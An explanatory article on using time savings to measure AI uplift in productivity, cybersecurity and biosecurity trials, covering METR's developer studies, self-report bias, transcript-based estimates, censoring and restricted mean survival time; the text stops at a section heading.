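# Time savings as a measure of AI uplift in productivity, cybersecurity and biosecurity studies

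## What uplift studies measure and why many of them measure time

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to artificial intelligence (AI) causes, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search alone. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI system, withhold it from others, set everyone comparable work and compare the results. A benchmark tests an AI model by itself on a fixed set of problems, so a high score does not show how much the model would help a person. Governments and AI companies use uplift studies to judge whether a model is safe to release and how it may affect jobs.

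Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them. Fifteen were randomized trials, and the median study had 110 participants.

The word "uplift" is slightly misleading because it suggests improvement, and some trials find none. Its meaning also varies. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that a RAND paper counts any gain from AI access as uplift, that the UK's AI Safety Institute meant help for people who intend harm, and that OpenAI has applied the word to differences between model versions. Comparing studies requires a broad definition, in which uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

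### The parts of a study

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. It was a wet-lab study, meaning that participants handled biological materials, whereas an *in silico* study is done entirely on a computer.

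The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They stood in for novices with bad intentions, whom nobody can recruit. The study randomly split them into two groups, or arms. The 77 people in the AI arm could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the control arm could not.

An uplift result depends heavily on what the control arm may use instead of AI. In this trial, the control arm could use the ordinary internet, including search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked LLMs on the laptops and the network. The AI arm had the internet too, so the trial measured how much LLMs help people who already have the internet, which may be much less than they would help people with no other tools. The comparison also changes over time, because search engines now often include AI, and an "internet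 only" control arm today has different tools from one a few years ago.

The AI arm needs the same care. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists the choice of models among the issues in chemical and biological uplift studies. Participants with several models can have one check another's work, which may raise their performance, but the result then no longer describes the single model that a company is deciding whether to release. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of instruction in using LLMs before the random split, so that training would not differ between the arms.

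Researchers also set the task and the time limit. In one laboratory study, participants received goals for five tasks, without protocols, and had 39 four-hour sessions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved problems and compared the accuracy of people's answers.

Accuracy is the outcome measure there, the quantity on which researchers compare the arms. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing one primary outcome before the data come in, because researchers who can choose among a dozen afterwards will be tempted to pick the most striking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for taking many measurements at key points along a laboratory procedure rather than giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. The two recommendations are compatible. Hong and colleagues registered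 one primary outcome in advance, completion of three core tasks, and also scored a milestone within each task, meaning a defined intermediate step that counts separately from final success. The assessors did not know which arm a participant belonged to.

### Randomizing people and randomizing tasks

In the laboratory trial, each person stayed in one arm for all eight weeks. Randomizing by person estimates how access to AI affects someone over time, including what they learn, what they decide to attempt and whether they finish. Its weakness is that people differ widely, so one arm may by chance contain more fast workers, and only a large number of participants makes that unlikely to matter. People who work together also share what they find, so Kelly and colleagues advise randomizing whole teams where that could happen.

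The alternative is to randomize tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers listed real jobs that needed doing on their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed, and the developers did the work and reported the hours. Every developer did some of the 246 tasks with AI allowed and some without, so a fast developer did not skew the comparison. The forecasts indicated how hard each job was before the coin flip, so the analysis could subtract much of the variation unrelated to AI.

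The task must be fixed before the coin flip so that AI can't inflate the amount of work counted. Earlier researchers counted lines of code or completed code submissions, and AI can raise those counts without any more work getting done, by writing wordier code or encouraging people to split one job into three.

It also limits the trial to estimating the effect of AI on jobs that people had already chosen. The trial does not capture cases where a developer would have taken on quite different work because AI was available. Randomizing single jobs may also miss the benefit of running several AI agents at once, as METR (2026) noted in a later analysis of its own staff's work. The design suits only people whose skills are already settled, because a beginner who has learned a laboratory technique from a chatbot cannot unlearn it for a later control task.

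The design can fail even with experienced developers. METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 developers, but selection effects grew severe enough that the researchers began redesigning the trial.

Both methods normally compare *allowing* AI with withholding it. Developers in the METR study could work without AI even on tasks where it was allowed, and sometimes did.

### Three typical designs

The table compares the laboratory trial with two others. *AI and the future of work* describes a workplace pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise that AISI commissioned from RAND, which used 2025 chatbots. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026)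 concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive cyber skills far more widely available. All three trials randomized people.

| | Workplace productivity trial (AISI) | Cyber exercise (Aguirre and colleagues) | Wet-lab trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 people from an online panel, as a sample of the UK workforce | 157 people in several skill tiers, from novices upward | 153 people with little laboratory experience |
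| AI arm | One leading model from early 2025 | Several leading models | Models from three companies, plus the internet |
| Control arm | No AI tools | No AI tools | Internet without LLMs |
| Task | Four general office tasks, such as planning work or explaining information to others | Three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges | Five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus |
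| Usual outcome | Quality score, time taken, and points per minute | Completion of a whole chain; time among those who finish | Completion of the core tasks; milestones |
| Decision it informs | How government prepares workers and the labour market for AI | Which kinds of attacker AI strengthens, and what companies and regulators should guard against | How seriously to take a model's biology skills, and what safeguards it needs |

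### Why time is attractive

All three trials measure time in some form, and in productivity research it is often the main result, partly because it has a natural unit. An hour means the same thing in a law firm and a software company, whereas the meaning of a seven out of ten on an essay depends on the marking scheme. Time also needs little grading, since someone only has to decide when the work is finished.

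A trial can need far fewer participants if it measures time instead of success, but this advantage depends on everyone finishing. Suppose AI doubles the share of people who succeed at a hard task, from 5% to 10%. A trial needs roughly 430 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold. If instead everyone finishes, AI halves the typical time, and about two-thirds of the finishing times in each arm lie within a factor of two of that arm's typical time, the trial needs about 17 people per arm. When nearly everyone fails, one more failure adds hardly any information, while every finishing time adds some.

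Finally, researchers can convert time savings into money. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, cutting a task from 60 minutes to 40 saves $20. The LessWrong essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* links the time people need with AI to the marginal value of human labour, and so to wages, but warns that humans and AIs are both bad at estimating how long things take. METR (2026) examines an estimate of national productivity based on the time people save with the chatbot Claude.

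### One result, several numbers

The same time saving can be reported as three different figures. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 40, the task takes 33% less time. The worker's output rises by 50%, from 1 task per hour to 1.5. The time savings factor, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it, is 60/40, or 1.5.

If *s* is the share of time saved, the factor is 1/(1 − *s*), and the extra output per hour is that factor minus one. The figures drift apart as the savings grow:

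| Time with AI, for a task that took 60 minutes | Change in time | Change in output per hour | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | +20% | −17% | 0.83 |
| 54 minutes | −10% | +11% | 1.11 |
| 40 minutes | −33% | +50% | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | −50% | +100% | 2 |
| 12 minutes | −80% | +400% | 5 |
| 6 minutes | −90% | +900% | 10 |

Going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the speedup factor, from 5 to 10, though the change looks modest. "50% faster" should mean 50% more output per hour, so that a one-hour task takes 40 minutes, but many readers will take it to mean half the time. Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in time, which is the time with AI divided by the time without, minus one. They acknowledge in a footnote that calling this a "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, because speed is a rate.

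Averaging time savings factors across tasks can also mislead. If AI cuts one one-hour task to 30 minutes and stretches another to two hours, the factors are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests that AI makes people 25% faster, but the total time rises from 120 minutes to 150, so the work takes 25% longer. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. They disagree because the average of a set of ratios is generally not the reciprocal of the average of the inverted ratios. One remedy, used in the main METR analysis, is to work with logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling cancel exactly. Comparing total times is also defensible, but it lets the longest tasks dominate the result.

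A factor for one kind of task also doesn't apply to the whole working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings at a factor of 1. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 20/8, or 2.5.

### The efficiency question and the capability question

These conversions all assume that there is a completion time without AI. That assumption is reasonable for the workplace trial. Productivity researchers mostly want to know how efficiently workers can do work they are already capable of, and hours measure that fairly directly.

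People who study misuse mostly want to know whether AI lets someone do something they otherwise could not do at all. The time savings factor may not exist for this question, because a novice who would never have completed the laboratory work without AI has no finite completion time to compare against. If AI halves the time a trained virologist needs, the efficiency gain is large, but the number of people capable of the work does not change. The natural measure of capability is the completion rate, which is the share of all participants assigned to an arm who meet the success criterion before the study ends.

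The two questions overlap because every study has a time limit. Hong and colleagues allowed 39 sessions of four hours, or 156 hours. A participant who needed 200 hours without AI and 120 with it would fail in the control arm and succeed in the AI arm, and the trial would record a gain in capability. If both arms had 300 hours, the same person would succeed in either, only faster with AI. A completion rate is therefore always measured at a deadline, and whether that deadline is realistic depends on how long the people of concern would keep trying. A participant who lacks some necessary understanding, however, may still fail after 1,000 hours.

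Speed can also matter for misuse in itself, because a competent attacker who needs half the time can attempt twice as many attacks. Aguirre and colleagues therefore report "efficiency uplift" separately from completion.

### Time as a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one that matters. Medical statisticians call it a surrogate endpoint and have formal tests for whether one is trustworthy. A drug trial may track blood pressure because strokes are rare and slow to appear, which works as long as whatever lowers blood pressure also prevents strokes. Hours saved are usually a proxy too, because an employer wants more valuable work and a biosecurity official wants to know who could cause an outbreak. Kelly and colleagues warn in general terms against narrow measures, including speed, that are easy to score but poorly matched to the ability being studied.

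Time can fail as a proxy in four ways. The first is that it can be hard to measure. A programmer who starts an agent and goes to lunch has spent either one minute or an hour on the task, depending on whether the agent's running time counts. People who estimate their hours from memory can also be badly wrong.

Some participants also never finish, so they have no finishing time. Suppose two out of ten people succeed without AI, taking five hours on average, and eight out of ten succeed with it, taking six. Comparing only finishing times makes AI look harmful because it ignores that more people succeeded with AI.

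Time savings also don't show changes in quality. People can finish sooner because they do worse work, or do better work in the same time. AISI scored quality separately for this reason. Its combined measure, points per minute, gives the same result for 10 points in five minutes as for 20 points in ten, though the two are equally good only in some jobs.

Finally, time savings fail as a measure when AI changes the mix of tasks people do. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, including tasks they would not have done before. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about "speed" and "value" in a survey of how people use AI. If an agent builds a dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken an engineer eight hours by hand, the time savings factor is 48. But without AI the engineer would have spent those eight hours on something else, so the gain is whatever the dashboard is worth,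 which may be very little.

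## How working time is recorded, remembered and estimated

A time savings factor compares how long a job takes with AI and without it, but researchers can observe only one of those times for any given job. Once a developer has fixed a bug with AI, nobody can measure how long the same fix would have taken by hand (the counterfactual time). Outside a randomized trial, someone has to estimate it.

Researchers get figures for time savings in three ways. People or software can record hours during the work. People can recall afterwards how long the work took, or how much AI sped it up. A person or a language model can also estimate from the finished work how long it would have taken without AI. In software development, where researchers have tried all three, the results differ enough that one method can show a gain in time where another shows a loss.

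The most common way to measure productivity depends on which studies one counts. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such tools, cites a review in which surveys of developer satisfaction were the most common measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that research explicitly about productivity relied mainly on time and counts of output. They listed 187 measures, and a typical study used five of them, so few of the results are directly comparable.

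### Hours recorded during the work

Software logs depend least on memory. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million logged events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tracker entries and calendar appointments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows developers at one company over time, uses the AI tools' records to determine when each developer started using the tools and how heavily.

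Researchers who use logs have to convert the recorded events into hours. A ticket that stayed open for three days may represent two hours of work. They also have to decide when a task ends. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but that code review then took longer, with more comments and a larger share of changes needing revision. If timing stops when the programmer submits the code, the measurement leaves out the extra review time.

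Asking people to write down their hours for each task avoids some of these problems, because they know what they were working on. The best-known trial of AI in programming used this method.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

METR's early-2025 trial, by Becker and colleagues, is still one of the clearest comparisons of measured time with remembered time. It is outdated as a guide to current AI tools because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

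The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The 246 jobs took about two hours each. The reported hours covered the work done before other programmers reviewed the code and the revisions made afterwards. For the few jobs that never got through review, the researchers filled in the average review time of the same group.

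Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The gap between the raw averages is larger, at 34%, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The main analysis corrects for this.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
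|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The experts had never tried these particular jobs, but the developers had just worked both with and without AI and barely changed their minds. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a fair idea of which jobs were long. They misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody experiences directly, because a developer who finishes a job in 119 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it.

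Screen recordings suggest one possible reason. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output and waiting. Some said the work took less effort with AI. If people judge duration partly by effort, work that takes less effort will feel shorter, although the trial did not test this.

The 19% figure also rests on self-report. One reason to trust the developers' records more than their memories is that noting the hours spent on a job just finished does not require imagining another way of doing it. The researchers also had some recordings to compare with the reported times. They labelled 128 of them, covering 29% of all the hours worked, and excluded 54 because the developer had broken the rules on AI use, the recording had failed for more than a tenth of the time, or the reported time differed from the recorded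 time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings. Because the exclusions mix all three causes, they do not give an error rate for the self-reported hours, but they do suggest that the data were messy.

Imprecise time records mostly add noise. They would produce a false slowdown only if developers had overstated their hours specifically on the AI tasks, which seems unlikely because they believed AI was making them faster.

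The result is less certain outside this group. Becker and colleagues found that developers slowed down more on the jobs they knew best, and thought AI might help considerably on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, reanalyses the trial, assuming that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is 66% to 79%.

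The gap between belief and measurement also matters because AI companies use staff surveys as evidence about how fast their own research is going. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, coarse questions, problematic framing, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The same doubt applies to METR's own 2026 survey, in which the median respondent reported a threefold change in speed.

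### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's second trial began in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run code over many steps with little supervision. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 jobs across 143 projects. The estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%), with both intervals including zero.

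METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest, but it calls the data unreliable. This is mainly because the trial lost the developers and tasks for which AI mattered most. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

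Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which cuts the total from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two jobs out of a trial because they would be miserable to do without AI, the trial records a saving of 10%. More accurate timekeeping would not correct this, because the trial has no data on the excluded jobs.

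The forecasts that developers made before the coin flip allow a partial check of METR's account. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. These estimates fit METR's account, since losing the most promising jobs would lower the average. But they cover only jobs that developers were willing to submit, so they can't show how large the savings were on the rest.

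METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which worsened the selection bias by giving people less reason to work without AI. METR attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but the two changes happened together, so their effects can't be separated in this trial.

Some developers submitted tasks but did not finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned this way. Others worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

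The change from +19% to −18% is therefore weak evidence of how much the tools improved. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. That seems right for selection effects, which METR considers the largest problem, but unfinished tasks and inaccurate time records may not bias the estimates in the same direction.

METR's proposed redesigns all involve trade-offs. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to comply. Randomizing by developer instead of by job would stop developers from holding back individual jobs, but people who don't want to spend weeks without AI could still refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of jobs, but it would also lose the realism of having developers do their own work.

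### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

If people will not work without AI, researchers can still observe the time with AI and estimate the rest. Amy Deng of METR tried this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026). Her data were 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. The method has four steps:

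1. To find the time with AI, Deng counted the 10-minute windows in which a staff member typed at least one message. A window counted once, even if the person wrote to several agents in it.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, condensed the agent's side of each transcript but kept the changes to the code.
3. A second model, GPT-5, acted as the judge. It sorted the requests into successes and failures and estimated how long an experienced software engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the successful output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero. So did setting up agents and fixing trivial bugs that an engineer would not have made.
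4. Deng divided each person's estimated hours for the day by the hours from the first step.

For example, if someone typed messages in 24 windows, the time with AI is four hours. If the judge estimates that the output would have taken 12 hours by hand, the time savings factor for that day is 3. Across the seven people, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

Deng regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. One reason is that the transcripts cover only the work people chose to give to Claude Code, including some they would never have done by hand.

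The judge also tends to overestimate how long the work would take without AI. It often counts the agent's work as successful if the user quits a session without complaining. It evaluates each transcript separately, so it can count work that a later session undid. Its estimates are also based on a generic experienced engineer, but METR's staff would be quicker because they mostly do work they specialize in.

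The 10-minute windows can overestimate or underestimate working time. One short message counts as a full ten minutes. But if someone then spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing, most of that time isn't counted, which makes the work look faster than it was.

Deng checked the judge's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for eight more from the resulting code and task descriptions. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human figure, and on a logarithmic scale the two correlated at 0.83. This high correlation shows only that the judge can distinguish long jobs from short ones, since it would be the same if the judge had doubled every estimate. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one. The human figures are estimates too, so the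 check doesn't compare either set with measured working time.

Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was below the factor calculated from the language model's estimates based on the transcripts, and most were below its 90% interval. In the early-2025 trial, by contrast, people were much more optimistic about AI than the measured times justified. So there is no standard discount that would turn a self-reported speedup into a true one, and a transcript-based factor may need a larger discount than a survey answer does. Deng claims only that the method should help distinguish a world in which AI saves no time from one in which it makes people 10 or 100 times faster.

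### Estimates from merged code

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, adapted Deng's method to public code. It took 7,524 pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers had merged into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change by hand, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It spread the estimated hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change, then added up each day's total for 41 core contributors.

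Epoch does not know how long these contributors worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor. Instead it counts the days on which a contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. Such days made up 2% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2025 (two days out of 101), 1% or less in each of the next two quarters, and 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

The 24-hour threshold removes the need to record working time, but the result then depends on the scale of the estimates. The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A day's work that one model estimates at 30 hours could therefore be 12 hours by another's estimate, which is long but possible. The upward trend is more reliable than the percentages, because a constant error would affect every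 quarter equally. The trend would be misleading if the models increasingly overestimated the effort behind recent code, perhaps because agents write more elaborate code than people would.

Merged code is better evidence of success than a user's silence at the end of a session. But Epoch's judges are given only the code, not the conversation that led to it, so Deng's comparison with human estimates does not validate their estimates. Epoch, too, treats its figures as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

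Kwa (2026), also at METR but giving a personal opinion, did not use estimates for individual tasks. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa asked how much more research that implies. In a standard economic model, researchers' total output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which their code output has grown and *β* is the share of their time that coding took before AI. This assumes AI helps with nothing but coding. If coding took half their time, total output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

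The same eightfold increase in code is compatible with very different hourly speedups. If code is a poor substitute for the other parts of research, researchers will shift their time to those parts as coding gets faster. In one of Kwa's cases, they spend only 17% of their time coding, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time coding. In another case, they spend 95% of their time on it and need to be only 4.2 times as fast. Total research output is similar in the two cases, at 2.75 and 3.07 times the old level, but the time savings factor on coding differs by more than five times. A count of merged lines can't show which case is right, but a record of how researchers divide their hours would help.

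Each line of code may also do less than it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as verbose, which Kwa describes as a sketchy central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output falls to about twofold. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5-fold, assuming that researchers are not using AI to add code of little use.

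### One person, three agents

Even a perfect record of the day does not settle which hours to count when agents work in parallel. Suppose a developer has three jobs that would each take two hours by hand, or six hours in total. At 9:00 the developer gives each job to a separate agent. The jobs are finished and checked at 10:00, 10:15 and 10:30. The developer spends 15 minutes on each job, writing instructions and checking the result, and answers email the rest of the time.

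| What the clock counts | Time with AI | Time saved | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from the first start to the last finish | 90 minutes | 75% | 4 |
| Attention time, when the developer is working on these jobs | 45 minutes | 87.5% | 8 |
| Summed task time, adding the start-to-finish time of each job (60 + 75 + 90) | 225 minutes | 37.5% | 1.6 |

All three factors are correct, but they measure different things. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for all three jobs. Attention time is closest to the labour cost, provided that the developer does something useful with the other 45 minutes and loses little by switching between jobs. Summed task time counts the same minutes up to three times, but it is what a researcher gets if the developer writes down when each job started and finished. It can make a saving look like a slowdown. If each agent had needed two and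 a half hours, the developer would have finished six hours' work by 11:30, but the summed time would be seven and a half hours, or 25% more.

Deng's method, which counts the 10-minute windows that contain messages, comes closest to measuring attention time. If the developer's messages fell in seven of the nine windows between 9:00 and 10:30, the method would record 70 minutes, giving a factor of about 5.

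The person with the highest time savings factor in Deng's data also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while the other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well have caused some of the difference in time savings, but seven people are too few to tell, and the extra jobs may have been less valuable. Deng suggests that future trials let participants work on several jobs at once, or assign jobs large enough to divide among agents. Researchers would then have to decide in advance which measure of time is primary.

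### Newer trials

Trials from the second half of 2026 try different ways around these problems but have not settled how much time AI saves programmers. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared task completion, time and quality with and without agents over two "focus days" at a robotics company. Agents matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. The results surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests in a cleaner setting had gone well. The engineers had little experience with agents, and by the second day the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability, but mostly not for whether the code worked. A study this short partly measures how long people take to learn a tool. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so inexperience does not explain every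 poor result.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving AI to every participant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

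This design fixes the hours and compares the results, so nobody has to finish a task. Participants also can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* had proposed comparing successive models in this way, but it warned that the measured speedup may exceed what people get in their ordinary work, because suitable tasks are clear and easy to grade, and AI companies train new models hardest on that kind of task. The comparison also has no arm without AI. Researchers could multiply the gains from one model to the next, but only if the task stays relevant as the models improve, and they would still need one measurement of people working without AI as a starting point.

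## Participants who never finish

The easiest way to deal with participants who never finish is to leave them out and average the times of the rest. For example, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices worked 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result covers only people who completed a challenge, and it was not statistically significant.

Comparing finishers' average times does not measure the effect of AI, even in a well-run randomized trial. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but if AI changes who finishes, the finishers in the two arms are different kinds of people. Their average times can then differ even if AI made nobody faster.

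A hypothetical trial of a helpful tool has 100 people in each arm and an eight-hour limit. Without the tool, 20 people finish, in four hours on average. With it, 50 people finish. The 20 who would have finished anyway take three hours on average, and the 30 who would otherwise have failed take seven. The average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.4, even though the tool leaves nobody worse off.

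The other trial tests a harmful tool. Without it, ten quick people finish in 3 hours and ten slower people finish in 7 hours. With it, the quick people still take 3 hours, but the tool misleads the slower people and they never finish. The average time among finishers falls from 5 hours to 3, which looks like a 40% time saving, but the tool sped up nobody and halved the number of people who finished.

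| | Helpful tool: without AI | Helpful tool: with AI | Harmful tool: without AI | Harmful tool: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish, out of 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Average time among finishers | 4 hours | 5.4 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average time counting everyone, up to 8 hours | 7.2 hours | 6.7 hours | 7.4 hours | 7.5 hours |

Equal completion rates would not make the finishers comparable either. AI could help ten people finish and derail ten others, leaving the total unchanged.

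In *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) describe the medical version of this mistake, which is to compare the health of patients who survived until a follow-up visit when the treatment affects survival. They conclude that the comparison has no defined causal meaning until researchers refine the question. Uplift researchers can do this by counting all participants, whether or not they finished, or by trying to identify those who would have finished whichever arm they were in.

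### Censoring and Kaplan-Meier curves

If a participant is still working when an eight-hour study ends, researchers still know that the task takes that person more than eight hours. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that the study ended or the participant left before researchers could observe the finishing time. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods also work for tasks if the event being timed is finishing the task instead of death.

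The standard method is to draw a Kaplan-Meier curve for each arm, showing the share of people who have not yet finished at each moment. If everyone stays until the deadline, this share can be found by counting. If some people leave early, the curve drops at each finishing time by the proportion of those still working who finish then.

Suppose ten people start a task and two finish at hour two, so 80% have not finished. Three people leave at hour three without finishing, and five keep working. One of the five finishes at hour five. The estimated share who have not finished then drops by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, which implies that 36% would have finished by hour five if nobody had left.

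That estimate assumes the three who left would have finished at the same rate as those who stayed. This is reasonable if they left for a reason unrelated to the task, such as catching a train. If they left because they were stuck, they would probably not have finished, and the right figure is 30%, since three of the ten finished. People in uplift studies often leave because the task is going badly, so it is usually safer to treat anyone who gives up as still not finished at the deadline.

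Researchers sometimes use both approaches in one study. Hong and colleagues found that participants with LLMs succeeded at one laboratory task about six days sooner. They counted dropouts as failures when comparing success rates but as censored when comparing times. Their success rates therefore reflect the actual outcomes of everyone assigned to an arm, while their times estimate what would have happened if nobody had dropped out.

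### Restricted mean survival time

An ordinary average finishing time does not exist if some people never finish. The restricted mean survival time (RMST) avoids this by averaging the time people spend unfinished up to a fixed deadline. Someone who finishes in three hours counts as three, and someone who has not finished by the eight-hour deadline counts as eight. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as

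RMST = average of min(*T*, *t*\*) = area under the curve from 0 to *t*\*

where *T* is the finishing time, *t*\* is the deadline and the curve shows the share of people still unfinished. In medicine a higher RMST is better, because patients live longer. For tasks a lower one is better.

If everyone in a group takes exactly the group's average time, the area is easy to check for the helpful tool. Without AI, 100% of people are unfinished for the first four hours and 80% for the next four, so the area is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 7.2 hours. With AI, 100% are unfinished for the first three hours, 80% for the next four and 50% for the last one, so the area is 3 + 3.2 + 0.5 = 6.7 hours. The RMST falls by half an hour, which correctly shows that the tool helped. For the harmful tool, the RMST rises from 7.4 to 7.5 hours.

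Unlike an average among finishers, the RMST compares everyone in one arm with everyone in the other, so the comparison is still randomized. But it mixes two effects. The half-hour reduction combines the hour saved by each of 20 people with the change in 30 others, who went from failing to finishing just before the deadline. The ratio 7.2/6.7, or about 1.07, is not a useful time savings factor either, since the people who would have finished anyway had a factor of 1.33. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) makes the same criticism of medical outcomes that combine death with health, where the effect is well defined but mixes changes in survival with changes in health.

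The RMST can also make a serious loss look trivial. The harmful tool halves the number of successes, but the RMST rises by only 0.1 hours (six minutes), because someone who would have finished at hour seven and now fails is counted as taking only one hour longer. With a seven-hour deadline, there would be no difference. With a 24-hour deadline, and nobody else finishing in the extra time, the RMST would rise by 1.7 hours. Royston and Parmar therefore insist that researchers state the deadline, and they suggest examining others as well. For uplift studies, it also makes sense to report the completion rate beside the RMST, because the completion rate makes the harm from this tool obvious.

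### Hazard ratios and regressions on log time

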